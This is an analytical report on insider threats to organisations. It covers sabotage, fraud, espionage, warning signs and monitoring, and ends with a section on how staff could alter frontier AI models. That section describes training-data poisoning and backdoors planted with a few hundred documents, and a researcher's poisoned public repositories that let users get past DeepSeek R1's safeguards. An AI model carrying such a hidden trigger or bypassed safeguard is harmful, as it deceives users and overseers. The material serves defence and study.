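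Finding these accounts would not have stopped five of the six logic bombs, because the insiders planted them while still working for the victim and the code needed no further login. Makwana planted his after Fannie Mae told him his contract was ending, using access it had not yet revoked.

### Closing access before giving notice

Moore and colleagues advise employers to disable every known access path before telling an employee he has lost his job. On Friday, the firm should therefore close all of Marcus's access as he walks into the meeting and check that each login fails. If a close friend or relative of his also works there, the firm should consider what that person can access. If it is dismissing several people, as Opexus was, it needs a separate checklist for each.

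Disabling accounts in time would have stopped Makwana and Muneeb Akhter, who both did their damage through access their employers had left open, but not Lloyd or Duronio, whose code was already in place. At Eaton, disabling the account set off the damage, so Marcus's firm should re-read his changes before Friday and have people ready to restore systems when it disables his account.

Taking a week to prepare is also risky, because Marcus keeps his access and may guess what is coming. If he has made a threat, the firm should send him home on full pay at once and inspect the systems while he is away. Suspensions carry the same risk. One company told a graphic artist that it planned to suspend him for absenteeism, and later that day he connected from outside and defaced its website.

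Employers need the same checks when someone resigns, because Duronio resigned, as did more than a third of the former employees in the 2005 study. Two employers in that study each deliberately let a departing employee keep limited access, and both former employees used it to attack.

A dispute with someone who is staying needs a milder response. After a demotion or a bitter argument over pay, the firm can remove access rights the person's current job does not require, change the shared passwords and have a colleague approve his changes to the most important systems. It should do the same when staff have heard rumours of layoffs but nobody has lost a job, as happened at Medco. Lin and Tinley were still working for their victims when colleagues found their code, so a checklist for leavers would not have applied to them.

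### When precautions create the grievance

Harsh treatment may provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. In CERT's model, a reprimand can make a resentful employee more resentful, and Moore and colleagues warn that excessive monitoring lowers morale and makes staff feel distrusted. An employee who has done nothing wrong may also resent losing his login before anyone has spoken to him.

Some of the saboteurs had real complaints. One woman, a database expert with years of excellent reviews, complained to human resources about her male supervisor and coworkers. She said the coworkers had made sexual remarks and overruled her technical decisions. Human resources did nothing. Over the next two years her reviews worsened, and the organisation demoted and later suspended her. She resigned, then learned that the organisation had sent her new employer only the recent, negative reviews. She used a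 shared account to delete data from her former employer's main database. The backups happened to be faulty, so 115 employees spent 1,800 hours re-entering the lost data.

Changing one password when she left might have prevented the attack, but so might a proper investigation of her complaint. Moore and colleagues suggest clear rules that apply to everyone, regular conversations with staff about what they can expect, and counselling for those in difficulty. These measures are sensible, but nobody has compared sabotage rates after considerate and abrupt dismissals.

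An employer can close accounts quickly and still treat people decently by explaining that every leaver loses access at the same point, paying what it owes on time, and letting them collect their belongings and say goodbye. One former network manager attacked his company's network after it stopped his severance pay, having found that he still had some of its equipment. He had told a coworker that he was angry about the money and would use hidden ways into the network to bring it down. The coworker told nobody, and the attack shut down the company's interstate and foreign business for two and a half days.

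An employer that closes access at once also loses a proper handover. Most people who resign are honest, and an administrator may be the only person who knows how an old system works. He can spend his notice period writing instructions and explaining the system to a colleague, who makes the changes from her own account.

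## Acting on warning signs and monitoring alerts

Most known saboteurs showed behavioural precursors, meaning conduct that people could have noticed before the act, such as open conflict with a manager. Bunn and Sagan cite a study by Moore and colleagues in which supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behaviour in 97% of the insiders. But colleagues often keep quiet about such signs, and most people who show them will never harm their employer.

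### The critical-path model

In 2015 Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, described four stages by which a troubled employee may become a dangerous one:

1. **Predispositions** are what the person brings to the job, such as a psychiatric disorder that affects judgement, a history of breaking rules, or ties to criminals or a rival organisation. John Walker joined the Navy after a burglary arrest, when a judge let him choose between jail and enlistment.
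2. **Stressors** are events that put the person under pressure, such as debt, a bad review or a death in the family. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, did most of his spying in the three years when his wife was dying of cancer.
3. **Concerning behaviour** is what other people can see, including arguments, lateness, security violations and unreported foreign travel.
4. **A poor organisational response** ignores the behaviour or makes it worse. After a violent outburst by Chelsea Manning, the Army demoted her, planned to discharge her and took away her weapon, but left her access to classified files.

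The risk grows as these factors accumulate, though good management or help with a problem can take someone off the path at any stage.

Shaw and Sellers support the model with studies of known offenders. In a 2010 study, 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review or a quarrel, before they contacted a foreign government. In a study of insider attacks in banking and finance, someone else, usually a coworker, knew specific details of the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases.

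The second figure is useful on its own because it shows that colleagues sometimes have information worth reporting. The first, like CERT's figure for unmet expectations, lacks a comparison with honest staff, as does Shaw and Sellers' claim that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". In their conclusion, they write more cautiously that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established".

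### Later tests of the model

The model's developers have since run a pilot comparison using a score derived from the model. Employees known to be good averaged 14.8 points, those referred for investigation 27.0, and known offenders 51.7. The groups were in the expected order, but the offenders' scores came from old case files, which investigators had probably filled with everything discreditable they could find. The averages also don't show how many honest people score as high as an offender, which an employer would need to know.

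Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* describes two tools for scoring people. One takes about two hours per case and the other about 20 minutes, and their results agree closely. The shorter tool is therefore a reasonable substitute, but both could be wrong about the same person.

The order of the stages is also uncertain. Shaw and Sellers cite an unpublished manuscript when they say that the factors seem to appear in roughly the sequence above, and they later list the sequence as a hypothesis for researchers to test. *The prince of insiders* (Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues, 2024) examined court documents from 86 thefts of intellectual property and found several complex routes to the crime. Recurring events included foreign travel, approaches to more than one organisation and presentations, all of which fit Linwei Ding's conduct at Google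 fairly well.

Whitty and colleagues also found that the thieves scored higher than the general population on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, and suggested that such people may look like charming star employees. A language model inferred the scores from court documents, which dwell on deceit, so they may partly reflect how lawyers describe a thief. But an earlier study by Whitty, *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat*, had similar findings. It drew on interviews with investigators, managers and coworkers about 99 British cases, and identified types such as the show-off and the career criminal alongside the disgruntled employee, so an employer who watches only for anger will miss insiders like these.

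The model therefore works better as a list of questions to ask about someone who has already caused concern than as a way to pick suspects from the whole staff. Shaw and Sellers mostly recommend the first use, but they also suggest monitoring people with particularly sensitive duties.

### Jack Teixeira's colleagues

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had a top-secret clearance, and his work gave him access to a classified intelligence network. From about February 2022 he posted secrets to a chat group on Discord, a social media platform, first as text he had retyped and then, from around January 2023, as photographs of documents. The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023. He pleaded guilty the next year, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

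At least four times, people in Jack Teixeira's unit had seen him looking for intelligence he did not need, according to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023).

| Date | What colleagues saw | What the unit did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was reading intelligence on top-secret sites | Told his supervisor, but wrote nothing down |
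| 15 September 2022 | He was reading it again and copying something onto a sticky note | Told him to shred the note, without checking that he did; wrote a memo |
| 25 October 2022 | He asked very detailed questions at a briefing and offered answers that seemed to come from secret material | Ordered him to stop; wrote a second memo |
| 30 January 2023 | He was reading intelligence again | Wrote a third memo; gave security officials a much milder account, without the memos |

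Three people understood their duty to report the full details and deliberately did not. Members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". Others were confused. Some thought telling a supervisor was enough, and some believed that a clearance and a login entitled a person to read anything on the network. The unit had added to the confusion by encouraging its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered.

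Teixeira had been leaking for about five months before the first recorded warning sign, so prompt reporting could not have prevented the leak. The Inspector General estimated that prompt reporting might have shortened the leak by several months. If the unit had properly reported the sticky note in September, security officials might have cut off his access before he posted any photographs.

The clearance investigators had also found unfavourable information about Teixeira, but they did not routinely share such details with a person's unit. His supervisors might have acted sooner if they had known. But they should not have had to rely on colleagues alone to report him. On night shifts he could spend hours unsupervised, and nobody monitored what he printed. A limit on printing would have worked whether or not his colleagues reported him.

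CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed..."* reports that the Air National Guard later took action against 15 people for dereliction of duty. This may encourage people in other units to report warning signs, but it may also teach them to report every trivial suspicion to protect themselves.

### Why organisations explain red flags away

The unit's silence fits a pattern that Bunn and Sagan describe in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*. Their main example is Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors for years, and the FBI had his emails to a foreign terrorist.

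Removing an officer took a lot of time and paperwork, and the Army was short of psychiatrists and middle-ranking officers. Hasan was about to move to another base, so his superiors could avoid the problem by waiting. Soldiers say a bad officer has been "packaged for export" when he is given a good review to get rid of him. Some officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination.

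The information about him was scattered, too. The Army kept detailed personal files only at each base and destroyed them when a person moved on. The evaluations that followed him were all positive. Two FBI-led offices each believed the other was monitoring his emails. The only inquiry anyone made was to read those evaluations, and the official who did so concluded that the emails were research.

Managers may also trust people because they like them. In 1984, after the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, officials suggested moving Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, because removing one community from her house would contradict her claim to be secular. Two Sikh guards, one of them her personal favourite, shot her that October.

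Bunn and Sagan chose these cases because they ended badly, so readers can learn from their guide how warnings get lost, but not how often. One of their examples is Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels", and apparently none of his fellow union members reported it. He was later arrested in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda, but Bunn and Sagan do not describe any damage he did at the plants.

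### Software that flags unusual activity

Some employers use software that compares each account's activity with its own past, or with the activity of colleagues in similar jobs, and flags the largest differences. It can detect conduct that no colleague has seen.

*ELICIT* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007) describes an early test at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government. The system recorded how staff used documents on MITRE's internal network, looked for signs such as unusual searches and printing, and combined these into a score for each user. Volunteers played the insiders. At the chosen threshold, the system detected 84% of the malicious activity with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. It flagged about 23 of 1,548 users each day.

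DARPA, the American defence research agency, later funded a larger trial. Senator and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, analysed about 5.5 million actions a day by some 5,500 people at a real company. A separate team planted traces of invented insiders in the data. Senator and colleagues reported how well their methods ranked the records, rather than a single detection rate and false-alarm rate. In the best result, a randomly chosen malicious record ranked above an innocent one 97.9% of the time.

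Among the 50 most suspicious "user-days" (one person's activity on one day), malicious ones were up to 65 times as common as in the data as a whole. If one user-day in 1,000 had been malicious, about 3 of the 50 would have been malicious and 47 would have been false alarms.

Both tests used real records of honest staff but invented insiders, who may behave differently from real ones. Much of the later research uses entirely synthetic data. The CERT team has published simulated logs for an imaginary company, and one widely used version has 70 malicious insiders among 1,000 employees. Few real employers have so high a proportion, so a detector that does well on this data may produce mostly false alerts in a real workplace.

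Google has provided some of the best recent evidence from everyday use. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that the company has run since 2018. The system learns which documents, database queries and internal services a person would normally use, given their history and the people they work with. Because real attacks were scarce, its developers trained it only on innocent activity. They report a false-alarm rate below 0.01% for detecting attackers, at least 150 times lower than MITRE's.

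Google reported these figures about its own system, which was in use while Ding's copying went unnoticed. His job allowed him to open the files he copied, so opening them may not have looked unusual.

An employer can also investigate a correct alert too narrowly. Coinbase did this when it dismissed some of its bribed contractors months before it understood the scale of the scheme. An investigator who finds one insider misusing access should look for others who have behaved the same way and for anyone who might be paying them.

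### Two insiders among 5,000 staff

The base rate is the share of all staff who are malicious, before anyone considers a warning sign. Suppose that a company has 5,000 staff, two of them malicious, and a detector that catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it will produce:

- true alerts: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- false alerts: 4,998 × 0.01 ≈ 50
- share of alerts that are real: 1.8 ÷ 51.8 ≈ 3.5%

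Someone the detector flags is probably innocent, by odds of about 28 to 1, even though the detector catches 90% of insiders. A manager who knows only the 90% figure may assume that anyone flagged is probably guilty. At the imaginary company with 70 insiders among 1,000 staff, the same detector would produce 63 true alerts and about 9 false ones. There, 87% of alerts would be real because the company has far more insiders to find.

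The number of false alerts also depends on the period the 1% rate covers. If it applies to each day's activity, the company gets 50 every working day, or about 12,500 a year.

A second sign can help a great deal if honest people who set off the first alert are no more likely than other honest people to show it. In the table, the company investigates only people who show both signs, and all the rates are invented.

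| Signs required | Malicious people flagged | Honest people flagged | Share who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first alert alone | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| A second, independent detector with the same accuracy | 1.6 | 0.5 | 76% |
| A second detector that also flags 30% of the honest people the first one flagged | 1.6 | 15 | 10% |
| Open conflict with a manager, seen in 60% of malicious people and 10% of honest ones | 1.1 | 5 | 18% |

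The third row is probably more realistic than the second. An engineer who joins a new project will open unfamiliar files, download more than usual and work late, so three detectors may flag her for the same innocent reason. A colleague's suspicion isn't independent either if he formed it after hearing about the alert. Better pairs of signs come from different sources, such as an unusual download and an undeclared second job or, in Ames's case, a Soviet contact and unexplained cash deposits.

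Requiring two signs also means missing more insiders. If the company also required conflict with a manager, it would flag only 1.1 of its two insiders on average, and it would miss the charming thieves that Whitty and colleagues describe.

### What false alerts cost

People who investigate many false alerts may stop taking alerts seriously. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and set off several alarms. Nobody checked until the protesters had spent some time hammering on a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months. The protesters were outsiders, but an analyst who gets 50 false alerts a day could easily start ignoring alerts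 too.

A false alert can also damage an innocent person's career. The CIA officer whom the FBI mistook for Robert Hanssen spent more than a year on leave under suspicion of spying. Even if an employer clears someone quickly, colleagues who saw security take his laptop may still suspect him.

Some warning signs apply more often to foreign-born staff. Shaw and Sellers list immigration from places associated with an adversary, and travel there to visit family, as potential indicators. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 staff were born abroad, and that the detector therefore wrongly flags 3% of them but only 1% of everyone else. It will flag 30 honest foreign-born people and 40 others, so a fifth of the workforce will receive 43% of the false alerts. Investigators will also find more minor violations among the people they investigate most, which may make the detector seem right.

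The Gandhi case shows that group membership can sometimes be a useful warning sign. Moving every Sikh guard outside would have kept both killers away from her. But that case involved only a few bodyguards, a recent armed conflict and a specific threat, and the proposal would have changed the guards' posts without accusing anyone. A company screening thousands of engineers has much less reason to treat birthplace as a warning sign, and doing so would offend far more innocent people.

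Mental illness raises a similar problem. Shaw advises security managers not to assume that an employee in therapy is no longer a risk, because treatment does not always prevent an insider act. This may be true in individual cases, but employees who learn that security tracks their treatment have a reason to avoid it. If they go untreated, they are no less of a risk, and the employer has lost a chance to help them.

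Whistleblowers are at particular risk from software that scans messages. Shaw describes a program that looks for disgruntlement by measuring whether an author expresses more anger, blame and sense of victimisation than their peers. Someone reporting harassment or fraud may well express all three. Shaw and Sellers' table lists complaints of discrimination and racism among the stressors of Aaron Alexis, who attacked the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. If investigators count complaints towards a person's risk score, they give managers a way to discredit people who complain about them, and discourage others from speaking up.

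Heavy monitoring may also make employees feel distrusted, and Bunn and Sagan warn that disgruntled employees are less likely to report odd behaviour. An employer could therefore lose the reports it most needs. Bunn and Sagan consider complaint procedures that produce results, praise for good work and action against bullying bosses cheap ways to reduce the risk, but they admit that nobody knows how much disgruntlement contributes to the most serious insider acts.

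### Keeping the first response small

Defenders of monitoring can accept the arithmetic and still argue that an alert with a 3.5% chance of being right is worth checking. Two real insiders among 5,000 staff are almost impossible to find by choosing people at random, but the detector narrows the search to about 52 people. At 20 minutes each, an analyst could check them all in about 17 hours, which is reasonable when a theft could cost millions. The chance is too low to justify suspending anyone because of an alert alone, but high enough to justify looking into it.

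Shaw and Sellers also say that early attention can help the employee. They want organisations to notice people under strain while a good manager can still change the outcome, and they warn against rough treatment. They describe a chief information officer who was dismissed for spying on executives' messages and hacked the company several years later. He blamed the rude and humiliating way security staff had dealt with him. It is impossible to know whether kinder treatment would have stopped him, but it would have taken the company very little effort.

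These replies are convincing only if the employer keeps its first response private and easy to reverse. Suppose software flags Marcus, the administrator, for opening 400 customer records late at night. An analyst, who sees his account number but not his name or birthplace, first checks whether a repair was scheduled. If it wasn't, she asks his manager what he was working on, unless the manager might be involved. The company should limit his access only if the explanation fails, and it should keep the reason from his colleagues while it investigates further. A threat to destroy data, or a large transfer already under way, would justify cutting him off at once.

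The same approach might have made it easier for Teixeira's colleagues to speak up. They feared an overreaction, so they needed to know that the security office would start by checking his activity, and that an honest mistake would not end his career. An employer can publish these steps in advance and tell people who report a concern what came of it, as far as privacy allows.

The employer should also count its false alerts by birthplace and other protected characteristics, remove warning signs that mostly pick out one group, and delete the record of an alert after clearing the employee. Reporting wrongdoing should never raise an employee's risk score. If an employee who has reported wrongdoing also copies 10,000 files, someone outside the management he has accused should review the resulting alert.

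## Comparing what actually caught insiders

Tips expose far more known frauds than monitoring software does. Logs are more useful once someone suspects a crime and needs to find out who committed it. Both usually come too late to prevent the harm.

### Noticing, identifying and stopping

A temporary employee at an American bank processed cash deposits and put them in the vault. Over three months the employee stole 12 deposit bags containing more than $92,000 and left fake bags in their place. All 12 customers complained that the money had not reached their accounts, but the bank investigated only after the twelfth complaint. It then used camera footage and transaction logs to work out what had happened.

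This case comes from the Software Engineering Institute's 2012 study of fraud in the financial sector. Customers noticed the thefts, cameras and logs helped identify the thief, and nobody stopped the thefts in time. A researcher who recorded only "how the bank caught the thief" could reasonably have credited either the customers or the logs. The bank could have prevented most of the losses without new technology by acting on the first complaint.

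CERT's 2005 study of sabotage also found that people outside the security staff usually noticed the damage, and that investigators then used logs to identify the saboteur.

### How victims discover fraud

In ACFE's 2026 survey, tips exposed 43% of frauds, internal audits 15% and reviews by management 13%. No other method accounted for more than 5%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Of the 1,044 cases for which ACFE gives counts by method, victims found 69 by accident and 50 through automated monitoring.

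The Software Engineering Institute studied 80 fraud cases, 13 of them by outsiders, and knew how the fraud was detected in only about 44. Audits exposed 41% of those, customers' complaints and coworkers' suspicions 39%, and fraud-detection software 6%, or about three cases. None of the employees who detected a fraud worked in IT. One employee used her privileged access to increase her own loans and removed the paperwork to hide it, but a routine audit found that the paperwork was missing.

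Audits look more important in this study than in ACFE's, perhaps because banks audit themselves more than most firms do. The share of cases exposed by people who noticed something is similar in both studies, since ACFE would count most complaints from customers and coworkers as tips. Tips exposed 40% of ACFE's banking cases.

Most of the bank investigations used records of some kind once they had begun. Of 62 cases with enough information, only about 10% showed strong evidence that nobody had used logs, often because the insider had confessed. In 20%, investigators used transaction, database or access logs. The rest used unspecified logs or a mix that included camera footage, phone records and print logs.

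CERT told a committee of the House of Representatives that detection software was weak because insiders' crimes resembled their daily work. Customers can notice that a deposit is missing without having to distinguish between the two.

### Time to detection

The median fraud in ACFE's survey lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, but 5% lasted more than five years. The Software Engineering Institute's cases took almost 32 months to detect on average. The two figures don't show that banks detect fraud more slowly than other victims, because a few very long frauds affect an average more than a median, and nearly all of the Institute's cases ended in a conviction.

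Frauds by senior people last longer. ACFE's median duration was 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees and 23 months for those by owners and executives. In the bank study, frauds by managers lasted 33 months and those by other staff lasted 18 months.

Frauds that automated monitoring caught had lasted a median of 7 months, compared with 12 for those found through tips and 24 for those the police reported to the victim. ACFE suggests that active searching uncovers fraud faster. That is plausible, but the police mostly hear of frauds that every check inside the firm has missed, so their cases would be old even if the checks worked well. Software may also be faster because it catches the frauds with the most obvious patterns.

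### How American spies came to light

In *Cold War Spies*, Taylor and Snow (1997) examined 139 Americans charged with spying. From 1976 onwards, at least 16 of them telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets. The FBI intercepted the approaches, posed as the buyer and arrested them.

Herbig's larger collection shows how much depends on that first contact. Of her 209 spies, the authorities intercepted 54 before they had passed on anything, while 56 spied for five years or more. One recent spy who failed was Brian Orr, a civilian computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory. When he lost his access in 2011, he retired, taking technical data about the network that controls military satellites. He later sold it for $5,000 to an FBI agent posing as a representative of China. The undercover operation kept the data from a real buyer after the laboratory had failed to stop him taking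 it.

Taylor and Snow found that 23% of the spies detected between 1945 and 1977 were caught on their first attempt, compared with 38% from 1978. They credit much of the increase to a 1978 law that let a special court approve wiretaps in secret. The court approved an average of 530 a year between 1980 and 1994, up from the 177 a year that attorneys general approved without warrants between 1965 and 1974. But the government had also decided to prosecute more spies, and Herbig describes a wave of young service members who volunteered to spy in the 1980s and usually failed. Any of these changes could have raised the share, and Taylor and Snow acknowledge that secrecy makes the law's contribution hard to document.

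They give no breakdown of how many spies were exposed by defectors, colleagues or relatives, so the evidence on those sources comes from individual cases. They stress how many spies made foolish mistakes. Aldrich Ames, for example, paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of about $62,000. Yet he went on spying for years, because a mistake helps investigators only if someone notices it and follows it up. The FBI was looking for a spy inside the CIA by 1987, dropped the search in 1989 and resumed it in 1991.

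### First notice in 19 cases

| Case | First notice | Identification | Harm prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Walker, US Navy | His former wife went to the FBI | Her report | No |
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | The CIA lost Soviet sources | Bank records and a former Communist intelligence officer | No |
| Robert Hanssen, FBI | The FBI lost Soviet sources | A file bought from a former Russian officer | No |
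| Leandro Aragoncillo, FBI | A colleague saw his screen | An audit of his searches, eight months later | No |
| Edward Snowden, NSA | He did not return from leave | His absence, then his own announcement | No |
| Joshua Schulte, CIA | WikiLeaks published the files | A criminal investigation | No |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard | Colleagues saw him reading intelligence | An FBI investigation | No |
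| Peter Williams, Trenchant | The company learned of a leaked product | An FBI investigation, then his confession | No |
| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter | Intelligence officials reportedly warned Twitter | The same warning | No |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Google noticed an upload from China | His account and network activity | No |
| Support contractors, Coinbase | Coinbase noticed unexplained look-ups | The look-ups, for some of them | No |
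| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI (allegations) | Staff found a recorder | Camera footage, among other evidence | No |
| Attempted bribe, Tesla | The employee reported it | His report | Yes |
| Timothy Lloyd, Omega | A server failed | Specialists recovered the code | No |
| Roger Duronio, UBS PaineWebber | Computers failed | Logs led to his home | No |
| Rajendrasinh Makwana, Fannie Mae | A colleague found the code by chance | Investigators traced the code | Yes |
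| Yung-Hsun Lin, Medco | A colleague found the code while fixing a fault | Investigators traced the code | Yes |
| David Tinley, Siemens | Colleagues opened his spreadsheets | The code in them | No |
| Davis Lu, Eaton | Systems crashed | Staff traced the code | No |

Colleagues or other staff gave the first notice in seven of these cases. In eight, the first sign was the damage itself or the insider's disappearance. The employer's own checks on computer use gave the first notice in only two, at Google and Coinbase, and did not prevent a large theft in either. In the other two, the first notice came from Walker's former wife and from an outside warning to Twitter.

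These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so the proportions would not hold for insiders in general. They do show how long it can take to identify the insider after someone notices a problem, as in Aragoncillo's case.

Employees prevented the harm in three cases. One refused a bribe, and two came across destructive code while doing something else. No permission or approval rule is recorded as having prevented harm, partly because a control that works seldom produces a famous case.

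### Preventive controls leave few cases

Any survey of completed frauds leaves out the thefts that controls prevented. As an invented example, suppose that 100 employees try to steal from their employers in a year, and payment limits stop 60 of them. Tips expose 17 of the other 40, audits and other methods expose 11, and 12 get away with it. In a survey of the 28 known frauds, tips would account for 61% of detections and payment limits for none, although the limits stopped more than twice as many thefts as all the other methods exposed.

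The Software Engineering Institute's researchers acknowledge that it may help to explain why technology detected so few of the frauds in their study.

Blocked attempts sometimes leave a trace. An organisation can count the payments and file requests its systems refuse, although most of these requests will be honest mistakes. Deterrence is harder to measure, because an employee who decides not to steal has no reason to tell anyone.

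### Did the other victims look?

Tips might also dominate because many victims had no other way of finding fraud. A victim's controls do affect how fraud is found. In ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2018), tips exposed 46% of frauds at organisations with a reporting hotline and 30% at those without one.

According to ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, 82% of organisations use some kind of data analysis against fraud, and roughly half look for anomalies. Among the victims in the 2026 fraud survey, 49% had proactive data monitoring, but automated monitoring exposed at most 5% of all the frauds. Even if all of those were at victims with proactive monitoring, the software would have exposed at most about one in ten of the frauds there.

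A lack of software therefore explains only part of the gap. Some victims may have bought the software without giving anyone time to read its alerts, just as the FBI kept logs that nobody reviewed. The survey can't show whether the software was poor or nobody used it properly.

### Organisations with and without a control

Comparing losses between victims with and without a control seems a better test of that control than counting the insiders it caught. ACFE makes this comparison for 18 controls, and all of them are associated with lower median losses.

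| Control | Median loss with it | Without it | Median duration with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Hotline | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 17 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |

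Data monitoring does much better here than in the count of catches, perhaps because staff who know about it steal less or stop sooner. But a code of conduct, which is only a document, is associated with the same 50% reduction in losses as surprise audits. A more likely explanation than the code itself is that organisations with one are better run in other ways, and the same could be true of those with data monitoring.

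Every organisation in the comparison had suffered a fraud, so the figures don't measure how many frauds a control prevents. They can even make a useful control look harmful. A control that stopped every small theft but no large ones would raise the median loss among the remaining frauds.

Such figures can easily mislead. Allowing for how common fraud training was, trained employees were about 1.2 times as likely as untrained ones to give a tip that exposed a fraud. ACFE says they were more than twice as likely, because 71% of the employees who gave such tips had received training. But 67% of the victim organizations trained their employees, so most tips would have come from trained staff even if the training did nothing.

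### Evidence that would settle it

A company with 200 branches could introduce surprise audits at 100 of them, chosen at random, and later have outside accountants examine all 200 equally closely. Without that equal examination, the audited branches might report more fraud simply because auditors had looked for it there.

In a study published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken ran an experiment of this kind on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Officials on some projects learned in advance that the government would certainly audit them, while the rest faced the usual 4% chance. Engineers then estimated what each road should have cost, to measure how much money was missing. The missing share of spending was about eight percentage points lower where an audit was certain. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.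 Audits can therefore prevent theft, at least where the people in charge expect them and someone can measure what is missing. A count of people caught would not include the theft prevented.

The same design would be impractical for espionage or sabotage because they are so rare. Suppose that 1% of companies suffer a serious theft of secrets each year and a new control halves that. Researchers would need about 4,700 companies with the control and 4,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a year at the usual level of statistical significance. They would also have to find thefts that the companies had missed.

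A before-and-after comparison would be cheaper. In ACFE's survey, 80% of victims changed their controls after the fraud, and 36% of those introduced data monitoring. Researchers could track losses at these organisations, but losses would probably fall even without the new controls, because the year of the fraud was unusually bad and the thief had been dismissed.

For rare crimes, an organisation can learn more from a staged test. It could ask a trusted administrator to copy a harmless marked file, then separately measure whether the system blocked the copy, how long it took anyone to notice, and whether investigators could identify the right person. The test would not measure deterrence, and a volunteer with permission has less reason than a real thief to hide his actions.

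## Mapping how staff could alter a frontier AI model

An employee can alter an AI model without stealing it, and so change the answers that millions of people receive. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that governments and companies have paid much less attention to this danger than to theft.

Staff work on every stage of developing a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In pre-training, a program adjusts the model's weights until the model is good at predicting trillions of words of text. Post-training then uses smaller, mostly private sets of examples, along with reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. The developer tests the result, writes standing instructions (the system prompt) that the model receives with every conversation, and adds filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

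| Point of alteration | Who normally has access | How visible a change is | How easily the company can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data and post-training teams, and outside suppliers | Barely, among trillions of words | Easily before training; afterwards it may have to retrain the model |
| Training code and reward signals | Researchers and engineers who run the training | A reviewer can read the code but may not foresee its effect | It can restore the code easily, but not the model trained with it |
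| Weights | Staff who train, store and release models | Crude damage shows up in tests; a careful replacement may not | Easily, if it has a clean copy |
| Standing instructions | Product engineers | Obvious to anyone who can read them | Within minutes |
| Safety filters | Safety and product engineers | Ordinary users would notice nothing | Within minutes, but it cannot take back dangerous answers |
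| Test results | Staff who run the tests or write them up | Hidden from anyone who doesn't repeat the test | It can repeat the test, but may already have released the model |

Companies publish little about who holds which access, so the second column gives the likely division of work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers tell regulators in confidence how many people can use, retrain or copy their riskiest internal models. The report would also count the people who can use "helpful-only" versions, which researchers need for some tests and which lack the usual safeguards. Someone with access to such a version can get dangerous answers without altering the filters on the public model.

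### Changes made during training

Outsiders can get text into some training data by publishing it where developers later collect it. In 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. But an outsider can't control which text a developer keeps. Post-training data is mostly private, so altering it usually takes inside access. An insider can also find out how the company filters it. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully because they expect attacks to come from the internet.

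Very little altered data may be enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model. Anthropic researchers did so in models of several sizes with just 250 documents. Banerjee and Aarne work out what this could mean for a model with 5 trillion weights. If a filter removed 99.9% of the harmful documents, someone would have to insert about 250,000 for 250 to get through, and those 250,000 would make up only about 0.0003% of the training text. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 13 billion weights.

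Suppose an employee adds harmful examples in January, the company finishes training in April, and a researcher discovers the problem in November. Deleting the examples takes an afternoon, but the company must then go back to weights it saved before January, repeat the later training, and check every newer model trained on the altered model's output. Developers increasingly use their models to write training data for the next generation and to grade it. Delaney and colleagues warn that sabotage of data, code, reward signals or automated graders could therefore compound.

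Removing only the unwanted behaviour would be cheaper, but nobody can do it reliably. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research body, ran a programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, meaning behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger such as a particular phrase. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), backdoors stay dormant in normal testing. Statistical checks of the weights worked much better on small models than on large ones. Working backwards to find the trigger was more successful, but the report describes the traditional methods as infeasible for today's largest language models because they accept so many possible inputs. Even after defenders find a backdoor and try to remove it, they can't be sure the model is clean.

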